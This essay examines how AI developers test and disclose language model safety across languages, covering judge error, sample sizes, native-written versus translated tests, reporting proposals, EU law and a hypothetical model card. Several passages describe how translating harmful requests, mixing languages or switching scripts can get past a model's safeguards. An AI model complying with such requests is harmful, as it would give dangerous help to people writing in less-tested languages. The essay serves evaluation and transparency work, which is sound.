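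Even imperfect judges can sometimes reliably identify which of two sets of answers is more harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares models' answers in English with their answers in the language of a web page they were given. One judge rated 50.3% of the English answers harmful and 57.4% of those in the page's language. A second judge's figures were 48.7% and 54.1%. Both found more harm in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo than in English, and less in Swahili. But both judges were OpenAI models, so they could make the same mistakes.

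### Averages and small samples

Even if a developer grades every answer correctly, it can still hide a problem by averaging across languages. If a model's harmless response rate is 98% in six languages and 84% in a seventh, the average is 96%, only slightly below 98%. But speakers of the seventh language get harmful answers 16% of the time, eight times as often as speakers of the other six.

Real differences can be far larger. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singaporean test of WildGuard, a guard model built for English. It scored 78.89% at detecting harmful content in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.32% in Tamil. The score falls both when the guard misses harm and when it flags harmless text. The average, about 41%, describes the guard poorly in either language.

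Publishing a rate for each language solves this problem but creates another, because each rate then comes from fewer requests. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, it still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 requests without a single failure:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A model that gets a perfect score on 300 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the true rate could be about 1.7%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns, and concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate.

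Comparing two languages takes many more requests. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time in French and 4% in Swahili. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The usual formula for the number of requests in each language is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If the judge catches only 60% of failures in both languages and raises false alarms 1% of the time, the developer needs about 3,000 requests per language instead. Sending the same requests in both languages can somewhat reduce the number of requests needed, because some requests are hard in any language.

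Many tests are much smaller than this, including Gaikwad's. Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe answers in English to the 50 standard requests, but given the margin of error, the true rate could be as high as 7.1%. On the other 25 requests, six of its answers in Yoruba were unsafe (24%), and the true rate could be between 11.5% and 43.4%. Gaikwad sensibly relies only on the comparison between English and the five other languages combined, and doesn't rank the five.

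Meta's 4,000 prompts per language for Llama 3.1 would be enough for most comparisons, so a large developer can test at least a handful of languages this way. Testing 140 languages with 1,140 requests each would take about 160,000 requests. A developer that compared all of them with English would also find about seven differences by chance at the usual 5% significance level, even if the model were equally safe in every language.

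Larger samples don't help if the requests are too easy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live*, so that test can no longer show whether they are weaker in one language than another. Developers need harder requests for the strongest models, and those take more skill to write and translate.

### Harms that translation misses

Even a perfectly translated English test covers only the harms its English-speaking writers thought of. IndoSafety, a safety test for Indonesia, includes seven categories specific to the country, among them regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy. According to Mustafa and Wu, none of the seven appears in two widely used lists of harms, from the industry group MLCommons and from Meta's Llama Guard. A developer could accurately translate every request based on those lists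 into Indonesian and still not learn how its model responds to someone who blames an illness on a neighbour's sorcery.

IndoSafety found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in the regional languages Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Translators usually produce formal text, but people don't usually write to a chatbot that way.

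Requests with local details aren't always harder for models, though. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares requests that mention local people, places and institutions with generic versions of the same requests. Models failed about equally often on both versions, but often on different requests. Of all the requests that failed in either version, only 40% to 45% failed in both. Suppose each version produces 100 failures, and 60 requests fail in both. A developer that tested only the generic version would get the failure rate right but miss 40 of the 140 requests that fail in at least one version.

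Adapting a request can also introduce errors. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports several cases in which a literal translation preserved the original intent better than a culturally adapted version. It is probably best to compare languages using translated requests and look for local harms using native-written ones. A native-written Indonesian test has no exact English counterpart, so a difference between its score and an English score could come from the requests rather than the model.

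Tests written by native speakers are expensive but feasible. Mustafa and Wu describe a Bengali test with 3,000 items from 30 speakers and an Arabic test with 12,000 requests from 110 people in eight countries. About two-thirds of the Arabic contributors came from Egypt, so even a test written by native speakers can represent some speakers much better than others.

### Are imperfect tests better than none?

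Gaikwad's test took about two hours on a laptop and has obvious flaws, such as machine translation and small samples. But native speakers could read the 35 answers it flagged as unsafe in an afternoon. If even five were actually harmful, the developer would have found failures that the English test missed. A test this quick is worth running to look for problems, as long as people read the answers it flags.

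A clean result from the same test would be much weaker evidence. The model might be safe, but it might also have misunderstood the requests, or the judge might have missed the harm. A developer that published the result as proof of safety could leave users worse off than if it had published nothing, because a company building a Yoruba product might then skip its own tests.

Even careful tests can be taken to cover more than they do. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili material on fraud and leaks of sensitive information to the joint exercise on agents, and native speakers reviewed it. Onuoha and colleagues worry that people will hear that a national institute has tested models in Swahili and assume the tests also covered hate speech and self-harm. They want anyone who cites a multilingual test to say what was tested in each language.

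In a language such as French, a large developer can already support a fairly strong claim, for example that its model fails on less than 2% of requests about a stated list of harms. Supporting that claim takes at least a few hundred well-translated requests and enough human grading to know how often the automated judge is wrong. In Hausa, the same developer could use existing data and a few native speakers to support a claim about single requests on some crimes. It would have to pay people to write a self-harm test in Hausa before it could make any claim about that topic.

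## What a disclosure tied to the claim would contain

A developer that tested French with 4,000 requests written by native speakers and Hausa with 300 translated ones can truthfully say that it evaluated safety in both. Researchers and an industry body have proposed reporting that would show the difference. Their proposals overlap, but none covers everything a buyer would need to know.

### Four proposals compared

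Onuoha and colleagues, who audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, focus on test quality. They want the model card for any model with a claim about a language to state how large the test in that language was, where its items came from and how people verified them. They also want developers to collect separate native-written data for long conversations, and to prioritize self-harm and sexual content.

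The audit's summary table, offered as a template, mostly grades the gaps in each language as mild, moderate or severe. It would make a poor form for developers, who would be grading themselves and could be lenient. Another table in the audit would work better because outsiders can check its entries. It lists the origin, format and size of the test data for each language, such as 315 human-translated requests for Swahili in MultiJail. But it describes only the test, so a developer could fill it in completely without revealing that its model had failed half the requests.

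Uppadhyay and colleagues call for a standard "multilingual evaluation card", on which developers would name the datasets they used in each language and account for contamination. They describe the card in one sentence and don't specify a layout, but they also say that reports should explain how the data was made and which claims the results do not support.

Their own checks suggest that the contamination entry would be hard to fill in. They looked for signs of memorised questions in seven open-weight models, using nine datasets that test ability. They found them in 67.9% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, released in 2019, and in 1.7% for Global-MMLU, released in 2024. But their methods rely on another model to reword the test questions, and models do this less well in low-resource languages. A low contamination figure in Amharic may only mean that the detector works badly there,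 so developers would also have to say how they checked it.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the most detailed advice on reporting results, although its brief covers only weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum recommends breaking results down by language, dialect or script, type of harm, elicitation method (how the tester tried to get a harmful answer) and disagreement between graders. It also recommends that developers validate models used as graders separately in each language. The elicitation method matters because a model that refuses a plain request in Hindi may comply when the tester mixes Hindi with English or types it in Latin letters. The Forum also suggests a datasheet for each test that includes the threat the test represents and its cultural assumptions.

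Yong and colleagues want developers to publish a model's score in its worst language as well as its average. They show why with older results from the XSafety test, where a higher score means safer responses. ChatGPT had the best average of four models, at 85.6, but scored 62.6 in Bengali. PaLM 2, a Google model, averaged 82.2 and scored 78.1 in Bengali. A buyer who chose by the average would have picked ChatGPT, even though PaLM 2 scored safer in Bengali. Vicuna, an open-weight model, averaged 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali.

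The worst score across languages can mislead when the tests are small. If a model's true failure rate is 2% in each of 20 languages and the developer tests 200 requests in each, chance alone will usually push the worst measured rate to about 4%. The developer therefore needs to publish the margin of error too.

Yong and colleagues are also the only ones of the four to propose a notice for neglected languages. Their disclaimer is for languages without safety training, so, read literally, it would not apply if a developer had trained its model to refuse harmful requests in Tamil but never tested whether the training worked.

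| What developers would report for each language | Onuoha and colleagues | Uppadhyay and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results | No | No | Yes | Worst score and average |
| Size of the test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Native-written or translated items | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Types of harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Method of attack or length of conversation | Long conversations treated separately | No | Yes | No |
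| Reliability of the grading | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dialect or script | No | No | Yes | Recommended for tests, not reports |
| Contamination | No | Yes | Recommends fresh tests | No |
| Notice for neglected languages | No | No | No | Yes |

All four reject using a single figure or count to represent many languages. None calls for an over-refusal rate, a margin of error or the languages the guard model works in. The Forum comes close on the last point by advising developers to test the model and the finished product separately.

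### What the law already requires by language

The nearest legal precedent applies to social media and online shops. Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers very large online platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must report how many people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language, those moderators' linguistic expertise, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

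The law fixes the list of languages, so a platform can't avoid reporting on Maltese by no longer claiming to support it. A similar rule for AI models would answer the objection that developers will shorten their lists of supported languages. But the law's list includes only official EU languages, so it leaves out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak.

Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, found substantial disparities in the ratio of moderators per language. But such figures measure effort, and a platform with ten Maltese moderators may still make bad decisions about Maltese content.

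Platforms' early transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act were difficult to compare because they used different formats and categories. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, standard machine-readable templates took effect in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026, more than two years after the earliest reports in October 2023. AI developers could avoid a similar delay by agreeing on a format before they start reporting.

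The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT was a very large online search engine, which places it under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that this is a first for a chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

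The duty to report by language probably does not apply to ChatGPT. The first paragraph of Article 42, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires both platforms and search engines to publish reports every six months, but the second, which contains the breakdown by language, mentions only platforms. The Commission's overview, however, says that search engines must also report their moderators' linguistic expertise, though it warns readers not to treat it as an interpretation of the law. OpenAI's first report is due around the end of February 2027 and should show which reading the company follows.

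Even a full breakdown would reveal little about whether ChatGPT handles a message about suicide safely in Maltese, because Article 42 covers moderation, not how a model answers. The yearly risk assessment is more promising because Article 34 requires companies to consider linguistic aspects in it, so an auditor could reasonably ask OpenAI for evidence in languages other than English.

Laws written for AI models require less information about language than the DSA requires from platforms. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish the languages each new model supports, which makes it harder to drop the list. But the law does not define "supported" or require safety results for each language. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely and does not appear to require such results. In the EU's Code of Practice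 for general-purpose AI, the documentation form treats language as a feature of the training data. A developer could apparently satisfy all three by listing 40 languages and testing safety only in English.

### A worked example

Plover is a hypothetical model whose developer lists 40 supported languages. The developer has tested its safety in eight of them with requests written by native speakers and in 12 with translated requests, but has not tested the other 20. A model card in the style many developers use today would read: "Plover supports 40 languages. In our multilingual safety evaluation, it responded harmlessly to 97.6% of harmful requests."

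Both sentences are true. The developer sent 9,600 native-written requests, of which Plover handled 98.2% harmlessly, and 3,600 translated ones, of which it handled 96.0% harmlessly:

(9,600 × 0.982 + 3,600 × 0.960) ÷ 13,200 ≈ 97.6%

The pooled figure is closer to the native-written result because the developer sent more requests in those languages. It also leaves out the long conversations, in which Plover did worse. The table shows what the same developer could publish instead. It draws on the four proposals and adds over-refusal, margins of error and guard coverage. All of its figures are invented for illustration.

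| | 8 languages with native-written tests | 12 languages with translated tests | 20 untested languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test size per language | 1,200 harmful requests, 400 acceptable requests, 200 conversations | 300 harmful requests, 100 acceptable requests | None |
| Harm types | Violent crime, fraud, illegal drugs, hate, self-harm, sexual content | Violent crime, fraud, illegal drugs, hate | None |
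| Format | Single requests and long conversations | Single requests only | None |
| Dialect and script | Everyday and formal language, including Latin letters where people use them | Formal language in the standard script | None |
| Grader | Two native speakers grade every answer | Model judge; a native speaker checks 100 answers per language | None |
| Harmless response rate, best language | 99.0% ± 0.6 | 98.0% ± 1.6 | Unknown |
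| Harmless response rate, worst language | 97.0% ± 1.0; conversations 88.0% ± 4.5 | 92.0% ± 3.1, before allowing for the judge's errors | Unknown |
| Over-refusal, worst language | 5.0% ± 2.1 | 11.0% ± 6.1 | Unknown |
| Guard model | Tested in all 8 | Tested in 5 of the 12 | Not tested |
| Claim the evidence permits | "Safety tested by native speakers. In the worst language, Plover gave harmful help on about 3% of single requests and in about 12% of long conversations, across six types of harm." | "Partly tested, using translations and an automated grader. In the worst language, Plover gave harmful help on about 8% of requests. We have not tested self-harm, sexual content or long conversations." | "Plover can write in this language. We have not tested whether it is safe in it." |

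All 40 languages stay on the list. Schools and businesses that work in one of the 20 untested languages learn that Plover may be useful to them and that they should be careful.

The developer should also publish the data behind this table with a separate row for each language, since grouping languages can hide differences between them just as a pooled figure does. Suppose Hausa has the worst results of the 12 languages with translated tests, and the guard model has not been tested in it. A company in Kano that wants to build a helpline for new mothers can see from the Hausa row that nobody has checked how Plover responds to a mother who talks about harming herself. It can then spend its small testing budget on conversations of that kind rather than on fraud.

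The grading of the translated tests is the weakest entry in the table. A native speaker checks 100 of the Hausa answers, but too few of those will be unsafe to show how many unsafe answers the automated grader misses. The developer therefore has to mention the automated grader in the claim itself.

A contamination entry would also help if the translated requests came from a public dataset. Plover might have learned to refuse those exact requests, so the 92% could be too high. The developer could also say that it wrote its native-language tests recently and has kept them private, which would give readers more reason to trust those results.

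### Money and expertise

Filling in the table takes little work because the developer has already run the tests. Improving the entries is more expensive. At an assumed $100,000 per language, native-written tests for Plover's other 32 languages would cost $3.2 million. A leading developer could afford that, but a small company or a university could not. A university that publishes a model in 40 languages could still fill in the last column honestly for most of them.

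Native speakers can write and grade tests of everyday harms without rare expertise, but the work is unpleasant. Onuoha and colleagues describe teams that limited how many annotators labelled each abusive post, to protect them from repeated exposure, and so had no measure of how far the annotators agreed. The problem is worst for languages with few annotators, which are often those whose data most needs checking. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that teams keep protecting their annotators but disclose why they have no agreement figure.

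The Frontier Model Forum describes obstacles to testing on weapons and cyberattacks in many languages, and money alone may not remove them. Export controls can restrict who may see the test questions, so a developer might be unable to show a question about a nerve agent to a qualified chemist in another country. Each translator or translation service that handles the questions also adds a risk of leaks. It would be unreasonable to expect the full table for these subjects in 40 languages, but the disclosure should say which subjects it leaves out.

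### Should developers name their weakest languages?

A table like Plover's could help people misuse the model. Someone looking for help with fraud would see that safeguards are weakest in Hausa and that the guard model may not work in that language.

Attackers could probably have found the weakness anyway. Translation software can put one request into 40 languages in a few minutes, and researchers have published successful attacks of this kind since 2023. The company in Kano is much less likely to discover the weakness by accident, and it needs the information to protect its users. There is even less reason for secrecy about self-harm, since most people at risk are ordinary users who write in their own language.

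The objection is much stronger for weapons. A developer that suspends accounts after a few dangerous requests makes it hard to try one language after another, and publishing the language with the weakest safeguards would remove the need to search. One successful answer could also do far more damage than a fraudulent email.

Pooled reporting is reasonable for these subjects. The Forum recommends publishing methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. Plover's developer could name the 15 languages in which it tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, publish the lowest result without saying which language it came from, and give the full results to a government safety institute. If the lowest result was bad, the developer should fix the problem before publishing it, because an attacker would have only 15 languages to try.

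Developers could abuse this exception by calling every embarrassing result sensitive. The DSA guards against similar abuse by requiring companies to justify each removal from their public risk reports to the European Commission and the national regulator. The Commission allows removals only exceptionally, when the information could create significant vulnerabilities in a service or undermine public security. An AI developer could likewise be required to explain to a regulator why it withheld the result for Hausa, and results on hatred or fraud would rarely qualify for the exception.

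### Could the table become a box-ticking exercise?

Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that multilingual evaluation could become "performative", giving an appearance of inclusion while hiding shallow support. Plover's developer could move all 20 untested languages into the middle column by machine-translating 300 easy requests and letting a model grade the answers. The card would then show safety tests in 40 languages, but the developer would know little more than before.

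If the details are published, a buyer can see that no native speaker wrote, checked or graded anything in Maithili, and can discount the result. But many buyers won't read that far, so the wording of the claim matters more than the rest of the table. A rule could reserve "safety tested" for languages in which native speakers have checked both the requests and a stated share of the answers.

Outside checks would help too. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and to publish the report within three months of receiving it. An auditor of Plover's table could have a few native speakers regrade a sample of answers in three languages chosen without warning, which would be much cheaper than repeating every test.

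Disclosure can also put the developers that test the most at a disadvantage. Plover's developer has to publish its 92% figure for Hausa, while a competitor that never tested Hausa has no bad figure to publish. The best remedy is to require every developer to include the last column. The competitor would then have to write "We have not tested whether it is safe" beside Hausa, and a sensible buyer would prefer the model with the known weakness.

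Onuoha and colleagues worry that companies could use evidence of poor data as an excuse to stop investing in smaller languages. They reply that the gaps can be closed, since the same process that produced substandard Hausa safety policies produced good Swahili ones. A developer could make that excuse harder to use by stating, for each weak or empty entry, when it expects to have a better test.
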